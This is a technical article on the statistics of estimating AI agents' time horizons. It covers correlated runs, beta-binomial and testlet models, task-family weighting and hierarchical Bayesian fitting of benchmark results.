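METR tried this model in March 2026 as one of eleven alternatives to its standard fit. It set the variance of q at 0.1 × p(1 − p), so φ = 0.1, and capped every success probability at 99.5%. With eight runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so the eight runs give as much information as about 4.7 independent ones.

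The beta-binomial model also changes the curve, because it penalizes surprising results less. Suppose an agent fails all eight runs of a task. If the runs are independent, this lowers the log-likelihood by 5.5 where the curve predicts a 50% chance of success and by 36.8 where it predicts 99%, nearly seven times as much. With φ = 0.1, the figures are 3.8 and 13.7, a ratio of 3.6. Unexpected failures on easy tasks therefore affect the curve about half as much, relative to other tasks. METR's standard fit is sensitive to such failures.

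A φ of 0.1 is probably far too low for tasks near an agent's horizon. With φ = 0.1 and a 50% average success rate, all six runs of a task would have the same result 9% of the time. For GPT-5, METR found that about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon had the same result in every run, which implies a φ of about 0.7. Six runs would then give as much information as 1.3 independent runs. Some of that correlation comes from errors in the human times, since a mislabelled task is consistently too easy or too hard for its stated length, but this doesn't make the runs more informative. METR says it didn't spend much time on each alternative. An analyst could estimate φ from the data along with the curve.

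The model also determines how to weight tasks with different numbers of runs. With φ = 0.1, five runs are equivalent to 3.6 independent runs and twelve to 5.7, so the task with more runs gets somewhat more weight. With φ = 0.7, they are equivalent to 1.32 and 1.38, so the two tasks get almost equal weight. Using task averages, as METR does, is therefore close to right when φ is high.

The beta-binomial model has no term for families. It draws q separately for each task, so twenty crosswords count as twenty unrelated tasks.

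### How much agent benchmarks vary between runs

Studies of run-to-run variation usually keep the tasks fixed and repeat the whole benchmark, so the spread in their results comes only from vR and equals √(vR/N) for N tasks.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores across its ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that, according to the paper's power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

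Those run counts are enough to tell whether one agent beats another on these 500 issues, but a claim about software issues in general must also account for the choice of issues. One configuration, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. That implies a within-issue variance vR of about 0.11, half of the total variance of 0.23. The other half is variance between issues, which adds a further error of about 1.5 points that more runs cannot reduce. This second error is probably an underestimate, because the calculation assumes the issues are independent and nearly half of them come from Django.

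The same configuration solved 15.5% of the issues in all of five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, those figures would be 0.5% and 88%. The gap is evidence that issues differ in difficulty for this agent. Mistral's Devstral-2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% on average, 49.1% in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the runs identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero, and the Qwen variant solved only 20% of issues in one scaffold, against 31% at its normal setting. Miller had advised against this shortcut because it can increase the variance between questions. At temperature zero, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time answers it correctly every time, and a model that would do so 40% of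 the time never does. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce it.

An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of one agent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, with an average of 17.94% and a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. Yet the agent solved 32.67% of the issues in at least one run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times. The overall score varied little (67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94), but the agent passed 16 of the 32 test points in some runs and failed them in others. It passed 15 of the rest every time and failed one every time. *AgentLens* deliberately used a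 model that was strong enough to finish many tasks but inconsistent enough to show variation, so half is probably a high share.

Scores on a single task can vary even more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model went from 0.10 to 0.70. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, so more runs of that model would have added little.

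Overall scores on some benchmarks also vary widely between runs. *AgentSWE* (2026) re-evaluated the same starting agent on five benchmarks and found standard deviations of 4.5 on τ³, 7.8 on OSWorld, 10.4 on BrowseComp, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. Each figure rests on only four or five measurements, so the true values could easily be half or twice as large. Even so, they are several times the spread on SWE-bench Verified, and a difference of a few points on these benchmarks is very weak evidence of a real difference without repeated runs.

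### Whether to pay for runs or for new families

The 80-family example shows what the same 1,920 runs buy in different designs.

| Families | Tasks per family | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 8 | 1,920 | 0.032 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 1,920 | 0.030 |
| 160 | 3 | 4 | 1,920 | 0.023 |
| 640 | 3 | 1 | 1,920 | 0.013 |
| 80 | 3 | 1 | 240 | 0.037 |

Doubling the number of families cuts the standard error by more than a quarter, even with half as many runs per task, but doubling the number of tasks in each family barely reduces it.

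New families cost more than runs, since someone has to write the tasks and pay people to attempt them. Suppose a new task costs cT and a run costs cR. A budget B then buys N = B/(cT + K × cR) tasks, and the variance of the average is (vT + m × vF + vR/K)/N. The variance is smallest when

K = √[ (cT/cR) × vR/(vT + m × vF) ]

With the illustrative variances, the best number of runs per task is √(cT/(3 × cR)). That is two runs if a new task costs as much as 12 runs, and eight if it costs as much as 192.

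Figures from Kwa and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the real ratio of task cost to run cost. They collected 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about seven for each task that had any. More than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost on the same task, so seven human attempts cost about as much as 70 runs or more. This makes the best K about five for a suite that tests one agent. But the same human attempts can be reused for every agent. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models, and spreading the cost over all of them lowers the best K to between one and two.

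This estimate leaves out the cost of writing tasks and uses 2025 prices, but K depends on the square root of the cost ratio, so a fourfold error in the ratio changes K only by a factor of two. Estimating vR takes at least two runs per task anyway. METR now launches six. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five, and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses four. These are already plenty of runs for estimating one agent's horizon, and further money should go to new families.

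Extra runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. Both agents face the same easy and hard tasks, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out of the difference in their success rates, and chance variation between runs makes up more of what remains. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

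Repeated runs are also more informative on some tasks than on others. An agent with a ten-minute horizon will fail nearly every run of an eight-hour task, so a second or third attempt adds almost no information. An evaluator with a fixed set of tasks should use the extra runs on tasks near the agent's horizon, where results are most often mixed, and average each task's runs before fitting the curve.

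## Choosing weights for task families of different size

After averaging each task's runs, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each task's success rate. METR gives a task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Two simpler choices are a weight of 1, which counts all tasks equally regardless of family size, and a weight of 1/n, which counts all families equally because the weights in each family add up to 1.

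### What each weight estimates

Suppose a suite has one family of 16 tasks, on which an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and 16 single-task families, on which it succeeds 40% of the time. If every task takes people two hours and the slope β is 0.8, the three weights give these results:

| Weight per task | Combined weight of the large family | Combined weight of the 16 single tasks | Weighted success rate | 50% horizon |
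|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 65% | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 1/√n | 4 | 16 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 1/n | 1 | 16 | 43% | 1 hour 24 minutes |

The longest of these horizons is about three times the shortest, and all of them come from the same runs.

Giving every task a weight of 1 estimates performance on a task drawn at random from the suite. Weighting each task by 1/n, where n is the size of its family, estimates performance on the average family. Weighting by 1/√n corresponds to drawing a family with probability proportional to √n and then one of its tasks at random, so a family of 16 is four times as likely to be drawn as a family of one. Few people would want to know that quantity, so the square root needs another justification.

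With two family sizes, the square-root result always falls between the other two results. With three or more sizes it may not, because square-root weighting can give medium-sized families a larger share of the weight than either of the other weightings does.

Medical statisticians make the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or practices to a treatment. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus document on how to state what such a trial measures, distinguishes an individual-average effect, which counts every patient equally, from a cluster-average effect, which counts every hospital equally. It also allows other weightings. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* obtains the cluster average by weighting each patient by 1/n, as in the last row of the table.

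### The weight that minimises variance

Statisticians also choose weights for precision. Suppose every task has the same expected success rate and the same variance σ², any two tasks in a family have correlation ρ, and different families are independent. The average result for a family of n tasks then has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n

The most precise overall average weights each family's average by the inverse of its variance, so a family's combined weight is proportional to n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. Dividing this equally among its n tasks gives the weight per task:

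w = 1 / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

This weight is one over the design effect. The best weight is 1 if tasks in a family are independent (ρ = 0) and 1/n if they always have the same outcome (ρ = 1). The formula also holds on the log-odds scale, on which METR's curve is a straight line. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* gives the variance of a cluster's log-odds, and inverting that variance leads to the same weight when all clusters have similar success rates.

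METR's weight is the most precise one only if 1 + (n − 1) × ρ = √n. Since n − 1 = (√n − 1)(√n + 1), this requires

ρ = 1 / (√n + 1)

The correlation would therefore have to be 0.41 in families of two, 0.33 in families of four, 0.25 in families of nine and 0.18 in families of 20. Rescaling the weights would not change these values, because both formulas give a single-task family a weight of 1.

Correlation may not fall with family size in this way. Someone who writes 20 related tasks may have to vary them more than someone who writes two, which would lower the correlation. But large families may also be the ones that are easiest to extend by changing a number, such as the size of a crossword, which would make their tasks very alike and raise the correlation. The correlations implied by Miller's clustered errors fit the second possibility. They rise from 0.09 in RACE-H, with about 3 questions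 per cluster, to 0.28 in MGSM, with 10, and 0.54 in DROP, with about 16. The square-root rule would need 0.35, 0.24 and 0.20. These results don't support the rule, but they are weak evidence about families of agent tasks because the benchmarks differ in much besides cluster size.

A better argument for the square root is that it is close to the best weight whatever the correlation. The next table shows the standard error of the overall success rate, in percentage points, for a suite with the same layout as the toy suite but an expected success rate of 50% everywhere.

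| Correlation within the large family | Weight 1 | Weight 1/√n | Weight 1/n | Minimum-variance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

Square-root weights give a standard error at most 7% larger than the smallest possible. Giving every task a weight of 1 does much worse, because half of the total weight then goes to one family whose tasks tend to succeed or fail together. At ρ = 0.3, the 32 tasks are then worth about 10 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula for unequal clusters, which also appears in *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*.

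An analyst who has estimated ρ could use the minimum-variance weight instead. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* works out the design effect for both cluster-size weights and minimum-variance weights in trials where clusters switch to the treatment in stages. But a suite of 79 families, many with only one or two tasks, gives a rough estimate of ρ at best. In the toy suite, the gain over the square-root weight is too small to justify the extra step.

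### When family size is informative

The derivation assumes that success rates don't depend on family size. They do in the first toy suite, where the agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks in the large family and 40% of the others. Biostatisticians call this informative cluster size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* mentions studies of dental health, in which each patient is a cluster of teeth. People with bad teeth have often lost some, so the average tooth is healthier than the teeth of the average patient.

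Weights of 1 and 1/n estimate the same quantity when cluster size is uninformative, so the choice affects only precision. When cluster size is informative, they estimate different quantities, and a weight chosen for precision may estimate neither one. The commentary *Estimands in cluster trials* warns that weighting for efficiency can introduce bias. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) add in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* that an estimator aimed at one of the two quantities may be biased for the other.

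*Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* tested this by simulation. The true odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment, was 0.84 to 0.85 for the average individual and 0.89 to 0.90 for the average cluster. Regressions that treated observations as independent recovered the individual figure when unweighted and the cluster figure when weighted by 1/n. The usual generalised estimating equations, in which the estimated correlation sets the weights, gave 0.92 to 0.93, above both true values.

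METR's fit is a weighted regression of the same kind, with 1/√n in place of 1 or 1/n. Family size would be informative for METR if agents did better or worse on tasks from large families than on other tasks of the same length. An analyst can measure the effect on an average directly:

weighted average − plain average = covariance of weight and success rate / average weight

In the toy suite, dividing the covariance of −0.094 by the average weight of 0.625 gives −0.15, so the square-root weights lower the success rate by 15 points, from 65% to 50%. The same calculation, using residuals from the fitted curve instead of success rates, shows whether large families do better than the lengths of their tasks predict.

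METR's shortest tasks are a harder case because their family size can't be separated from their length. SWAA's families are large and its tasks all short, while HCAST's families are small and its tasks longer. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* describes how cluster size can distort a predictor's apparent relationship with the outcome when the predictor, here human time, is spread unevenly across clusters of different size. SWAA's single-step questions also differ from the other tasks in format. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. A smooth curve averages over this jump, and the weights determine how much each side counts.

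This table shows how the first version of the suite divides its total weight. It assumes that families within each source are equal in size and that each RE-Bench task is its own family, as METR's labels suggest.

| Source | Tasks | Families | Share at weight 1 | Share at 1/√n | Share at 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 5 | 39% | 20% | 9% |
| HCAST | 97 | 46 | 57% | 73% | 79% |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 7 | 4% | 8% | 12% |

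The share on the easiest tasks matters because the log-likelihood reacts strongly to unexpected failures. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 98% of ten-second tasks, 85% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks. Give the ten-second tasks SWAA's share of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two groups. Fitting METR's curve then gives:

| Weight per task | Share on ten-second tasks | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
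|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.52 | 15.1 hours | 64 minutes |
| 1/√n | 20% | 0.61 | 12.7 hours | 77 minutes |
| 1/n | 9% | 0.67 | 11.4 hours | 87 minutes |

The agent's results are the same in every row. A curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results alone would predict 99.8% success on the ten-second tasks and a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours. The agent falls short of 99.8%, so the fitted curve is shallower, especially when the short tasks have more weight. If the agent did succeed on 99.8% of them, all three weights would give 10.5 hours. The weights matter because the curve doesn't fit the short tasks, so an analyst could reduce their effect by changing the curve.

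### How much the weights move METR's horizons

The most direct evidence suggests that family weights have little effect on time horizons. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR reports that removing the weights, so that every task counts equally, changes its time horizons by less than 10%, as does dropping the SWAA tasks altogether. By comparison, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

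In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues also tested the weights, but mainly for their effect on the trend. They projected the date at which an agent would reach a one-month horizon, then repeated the projection with ten combinations of settings, varying the penalty on the slope and whether they used the family weights. They also tried weights of 1/n on a slightly earlier version of their data and analysis. They concluded that the fitted trend isn't sensitive to the weights.

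A different choice of weights can change individual models' horizons without changing the trend. If it doubled every model's horizon, for example, the doubling time would stay the same. In the worked extrapolation from o1, halving the horizon delays the date of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. The trend matters more for forecasting and is also less likely to change with the weights.

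A larger effect appears in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 post that estimated horizons from published benchmark scores. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, so METR fixed the slope at 0.6 and chose the horizon that made the curve's average predicted success rate match the agent's score. When METR tested this method on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the original horizons, and usually within 25%. METR thought the family weights probably caused most of the discrepancy, since a plain overall score counts every task equally. But the method also fixes the slope and ignores which tasks the agent solved, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights. The March 2026 check is better evidence of that effect because it changed only the weights.

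The weights have a small effect on METR's horizons partly because the largest block of related tasks, SWAA, is far from where most agents' curves cross 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) succeeded on 99% of the SWAA tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 on nearly all of them, so those tasks fit the curve whatever their weight. The tasks that largely determine a strong agent's horizon come mostly from small families. In the first version, each task in a typical HCAST family of two had a weight of 0.71, compared with 1 for a task in a family of its own, and setting both weights to 1 cannot change an average much.

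METR's check compares weights of 1/√n with equal weights but not with 1/n, which would shift weight towards single-task families. The five RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1 have about 2% of the total weight if every task counts equally, about 4% under METR's rule and 6% under 1/n. Weights of 1/n would probably lengthen the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which does far better on those tasks than on others of similar length.

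The effect could also be much larger on a benchmark where one family dominates. On SWE-bench Verified, where Kwa and colleagues counted repositories as families, Django has about 46% of the weight if every issue counts equally, at least 22% under the square-root rule and 8% under 1/n. If an agent solves 70% of Django issues and 50% of the rest, all of similar length, its overall success rate is 59% when issues are weighted equally and 52% when repositories are. With a slope of 0.8, its time horizon is about one and a half times as long with equal issue weights as with equal repository weights.

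### Weights as a statement of which tasks matter

Some would say that the weights should depend on what the horizon is supposed to describe. A time horizon is always relative to a set of tasks, and any weighting implies a particular mix of tasks, even giving every task a weight of 1. If every task counts equally, adding 15 crosswords to the suite gives crosswords more weight, although the work the suite represents hasn't changed. The trials literature recommends choosing the question first and then the weights that suit it. If the horizon is meant to predict how much software research AI agents could take over, each kind of task would count in proportion to the working time people spend on it.

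Adding tasks to a suite or removing them changes their weights from or to zero, and this can change horizon estimates substantially. When METR updated its suite to version 1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and writes that the update showed the importance of defining the distribution it wants to measure.

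Nobody has defined that distribution. In a list of the measure's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors calls the distribution behind the suite "not super well-defined" and writes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. The number of tasks of each kind therefore reflects how METR develops its tests, and an analyst can learn little from it about how common the work is.

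Counting families equally doesn't solve this, since families aren't a random sample of kinds of work either. An average over families also means little if it depends on how METR labels them, and 1/n is the most sensitive of the three weights to those labels. If METR split a family of four tasks into two families of two, the tasks' combined weight would double under 1/n but rise by only 41% under the square-root rule.

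Weighting tasks by importance can also reduce precision. If an analyst gave a fifth of the 228 tasks five times the weight of the others, the suite would give about as precise an estimate as 127 equally weighted tasks, even if all the tasks were independent. The analyst could also choose the weights after seeing the results to get a longer or shorter horizon.

Kwa and colleagues claim only that their weights keep the suite diverse, not that they measure importance. For that purpose, square-root weighting is a reasonable default because it stops any one family from dominating and loses little precision at any plausible correlation. An analyst with a defined population of work should use weights that match it, fix them before looking at the results, and accept a wider interval.

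Reporting the horizon under all three weights takes little extra work. If the three estimates agree, the reader can ignore the issue. If they differ by more than a few per cent, the family sizes or the fit of the curve need checking before anyone relies on the number. Others can do this for the models METR has evaluated, using its published data, and its interactive chart shows each task's weight by the size or opacity of its point.

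## Fitting testlet and hierarchical models

Weights limit how much a large family counts, but they don't account for what its tasks have in common. A testlet model accounts for this by adding a term for each family to the success curve. Test theorists developed these models for exams in which several questions share a reading passage, and an analyst can adapt them to agents with a few changes.

### The testlet model

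Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added one term to the two-parameter model of item response theory:

logit p = aᵢ × (θⱼ − bᵢ − γⱼ,d(i))

Here p is the probability that person j answers question i correctly, and logit p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The person's ability is θⱼ, the question's difficulty is bᵢ, and the slope aᵢ sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The testlet that contains question i is d(i). The new term, γ, is how much harder that testlet is for that person than their ability would suggest. A student who knows nothing about whales has a positive γ on a passage about whales, which lowers their chance of answering each question on that passage correctly.

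γ is a random effect, meaning that the analyst treats its values as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the variance of that distribution. The variance can differ between testlets, as it does in *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017), a tutorial on fitting such models. A variance of zero means that every γ is zero and local independence holds. With a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 1, a student who has even odds on a typical passage has a 27% chance on a passage that is one standard deviation harder for them, and 73% on one that is one standard deviation easier.

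Bradlow and colleagues were concerned about adaptive tests, which stop once the standard error of a student's estimated ability is small enough. A model that wrongly assumes independent responses understates this error, so the test stops too early.

Wang and Wilson's Rasch testlet model (2005) sets every slope to 1, leaving θⱼ − bᵢ plus a testlet effect. The bifactor model is more flexible because it has one slope for general ability and another for the testlet. DeMars's *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests* (2006) shows that the testlet model is a bifactor model in which the two slopes are proportional for all the questions in a testlet. She compared the models on answers from 5,000 students to each of two tests from PISA 2000, an international survey of school students. On the maths test, the bifactor model fitted much better than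 the testlet model. On the reading test, most of the improvement came from including any testlet effect.

Bifactor models are probably too flexible for agent data because they estimate two slopes for each task, and results from 20 models are far too few to do that for 228 tasks.

### The cost of ignoring testlets

Test theorists measure a test's precision by its reliability, the squared correlation between estimated and true ability. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, found that the traditional calculation overstated the reliability of two reading tests made up of four testlets.

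DeMars measured the error by simulation, where the true abilities are known. She generated answers from 2,000 students to tests of 25 or 50 questions, grouped in testlets of five, and repeated this 100 times. In the next table, the best available figure is the true reliability for the simulated tests and the testlet models' estimate for the PISA tests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

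| Test | Reliability with testlets ignored | Best available figure | Standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 25 questions | 0.83 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Simulated, 50 questions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 15% |
| PISA maths | 0.80 | 0.75 | 11% |
| PISA reading | 0.89 | 0.87 | 8% |

These errors are small compared with the factor of three that Miller found on DROP, where the clusters are larger. They can be even smaller for a whole exam. *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?* (Wainer and Lukhele, 1997) found that modelling the testlets made very little difference to the overall reliability of four forms of the English test, but a larger difference in analyses of individual sections. An agent's horizon is more like a section score, because it depends mainly on tasks of about that length.

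Ignoring testlets also biases the slopes. In DeMars's 50-question simulation, the true slopes averaged 1. The model that ignored testlets underestimated them by 0.06 for questions with no testlet effect and by 0.31 for those with the strongest. The typical error in a question's difficulty more than doubled where the testlet effect was strongest, although questions didn't look consistently easier or harder. The students' scores barely changed, and on the PISA data the scores from all the models correlated at 0.99 or higher with one another.

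The slope can be biased in either direction. DeMars reports that Bradlow and colleagues found slopes too low for questions in testlets and too high for independent ones. She also reports that Wainer and Wang (2001), in *Using a New Statistical Model for Testlets to Score TOEFL*, found slopes too low on one test and too high on another. For an agent, a slope that is too low leaves the estimated 50% horizon roughly unchanged but shortens the estimated 80% horizon.

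Adding testlet terms can make difficulty estimates less accurate when the questions are independent. In that case, the typical error in difficulty on DeMars's 25-question test was 0.14 with the bifactor model, 0.08 with the testlet model and 0.09 with no testlet terms. The testlet model was therefore a safer choice than the more complex bifactor model.

### A testlet model for agents

For agents, human time supplies most of a task's difficulty, and random effects cover the rest:

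difficulty = log t + u + v

logit p = β × (log h − difficulty − g)

Each agent has its own slope β and horizon h, and t is the task's human time. The family effect u is the same for every agent and every task in the family, and the task effect v is the same for every agent. The agent-by-family effect g, the counterpart of γ, is specific to one agent and one family. All three effects have a mean of zero. If they are all exactly zero, the formula is METR's regression. Otherwise h is the typical horizon, which is the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length.

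The effects are in units of log time, so an effect of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the tasks are as hard for the agent as tasks that take people twice as long.

The family effect u describes a family that is hard for every agent, and g describes one that is hard for a particular agent. Suppose agent A has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8. Its curve predicts 50% success on two-hour crosswords, but it succeeds in only 20% of its runs. The crosswords are then as hard for it as tasks 5.7 times as long. The next table gives the same multiple for three other agents in two invented cases.

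| Agent | Case 1: hard for every agent | Case 2: hard for agent A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| B | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Average (of logarithms) | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Left over for agent A | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The average estimates the family effect, and the remainder estimates agent A's own effect, without correcting for chance. Real data probably contain both effects. The average correlation between agents' residuals is 0.38, well above zero, but it would be near 1 if agents shared all their difficulties and ran each task often enough.

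A fit to agent A alone can't distinguish the two cases. u and g then appear in the likelihood only as a sum, so a family effect of 1.73 with no agent effect fits exactly as well as the reverse. The fit can still estimate the combined spread, which is enough to compute an interval for agent A's horizon.

Comparisons between agents depend on how much of the spread between families is shared across agents. If the combined spread is 1.12 in log time, 80 equal-sized families give each agent's log horizon a standard error of 0.125 from this source. If all of the spread is shared, it cancels when two agents attempt the same tasks and adds no error to the difference between their log horizons. If none of it is shared, the difference has a standard error of 0.177, so the 95% interval for the ratio of their horizons extends by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. Agent A's results alone are consistent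 with either case.

### Fitting the model in order

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations. Hierarchical models have effects at several levels, such as tasks within families. Analysts can use most of the same workflow for time horizons.

The data need only one row for each pair of agent and task, with the number of successes and the number of runs. Twenty agents, 228 tasks and six runs per task give 4,560 rows instead of 27,360. This loses no information because the order of the runs doesn't matter. A plain binomial model treats the six runs as independent given u, v and g, so it counts six failures at one task as six separate pieces of evidence, even though the agent may find that particular task unusually hard. To allow for this, the model needs either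 a further effect for each pair of agent and task or a beta-binomial in place of the binomial.

The analyst then chooses a prior for the spread of each effect, which is a distribution describing how plausible different values are before seeing the data. A common choice is the half-normal, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. With a scale of 1, it gives a 95% chance that the spread is below about 2. That range is wide in log time, since with a spread of 2, a family one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as tasks about seven times as long.

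The prior on the spread of task effects should allow for errors in the human time estimates, because the task effect has to account for them. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log time if the errors are normally distributed on that scale. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 gives only about a 3% chance of a standard deviation at least that large, so it would be too tight.

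Luettgau and colleagues use a prior with a scale of 0.1 for the log-odds spread between domains such as coding and reasoning. Under that prior, if the average success rate is 50%, a domain one standard deviation above average would almost certainly have a success rate of no more than 55%. Yet in their data Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The data outweighed the prior because each domain had more than a thousand questions, but they might not with only two or three tasks in a family.

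Luettgau and colleagues estimate the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the priors. They run four chains, discard the first 2,000 draws as warm-up, and keep 2,000 to 4,000. The chains should agree, as indicated by a Gelman–Rubin statistic close to 1. There should also be few or no divergences, which are a sign that the sampler had difficulty exploring part of the distribution. Writing each effect as its spread multiplied by a standard normal variable often reduces divergences.

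Maximum likelihood is faster but can fail without warning. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated clustered questions and found that maximum likelihood sometimes estimated both the cluster and question variances as zero. This reduced the model to an ordinary regression, which missed the simulated clustering.

When a family has only one task, u and v always occur together, so the family's data can't separate them. The model divides their sum according to the spreads it estimates from larger families. The JAGS tutorial gives standalone questions no testlet effect. Doing the same for agents would be a mistake, because it would treat a task as more predictable just because nobody had written a second one like it. If the family and task spreads are both 1, omitting the family effect would give a lone task twice the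 weight it should have.

The number of agents limits what the analyst can estimate. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke note in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that testlet models need enough questions in each testlet to estimate its effects and enough people to estimate its variance. With about 20 agents, many of them successive versions from one company, estimating one spread of agent-by-family effects for the whole suite is safer than estimating one for each family.

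The last step is to simulate new results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If only 70% of the simulated sets of runs are unanimous, against 83% in METR's data, the model understates the agreement between runs. The analyst can also check whether the model reproduces how often tasks in a family have the same outcome and the jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST tasks. A harder test is to leave out whole families, refit the model, and predict their results.

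### Shrinkage

A hierarchical model doesn't take a family's results at face value. It pulls each estimated effect towards zero, and pulls harder when the family has few tasks. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. If the agents' abilities are known and every task has many runs, the estimate is

estimated u = observed average × σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_v² / n)

where σ_u and σ_v are the spreads of the family and task effects and n is the number of tasks in the family. Suppose that, averaged over many agents, the tasks in a crossword family turn out as hard as tasks 5.7 times as long. The next table shows how hard the model would estimate the family to be, with a task spread of 1.

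| Tasks in the family | Estimate if the family spread is 1 | Estimate if the family spread is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as long | 1.07 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 4.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 5.2 times | 2.2 times |

One hard crossword is weak evidence that crosswords are hard, since that task may be unusual, but twenty hard crosswords are strong evidence. As the last column shows, if a tight prior holds the family spread near 0.2, the model attributes nearly all the difficulty to individual tasks, and five hard crosswords barely change the predicted difficulty of a sixth.

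The same spreads determine how much each family counts towards an agent's horizon. For tasks of similar length, a family's weight is proportional to 1/(σ_u² + σ_v²/n). This is the minimum-variance weight when tasks in the same family have a correlation of σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_v²). With both spreads at 1, a family of 20 tasks counts as much as 1.9 single-task families, compared with 4.5 under METR's square-root rule. An analyst who fits a hierarchical model should therefore leave out METR's family weights, because they would discount large families a second time.

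### Uses on AI benchmarks

HiBayES shows how much this weighting can matter. Luettgau and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model put Claude's overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two domain scores, which describes the average domain. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, the score on the average question. Two domains are far too few to estimate how much domains differ, so the model's forecast for a third would depend heavily on the prior.

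A second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two in each of two domains. It uses separate domain and benchmark effects for each language model, which is an agent-by-family effect without a shared family effect. Both language models scored much lower on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, than on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but the statistical model has no term for a benchmark that is hard for both.

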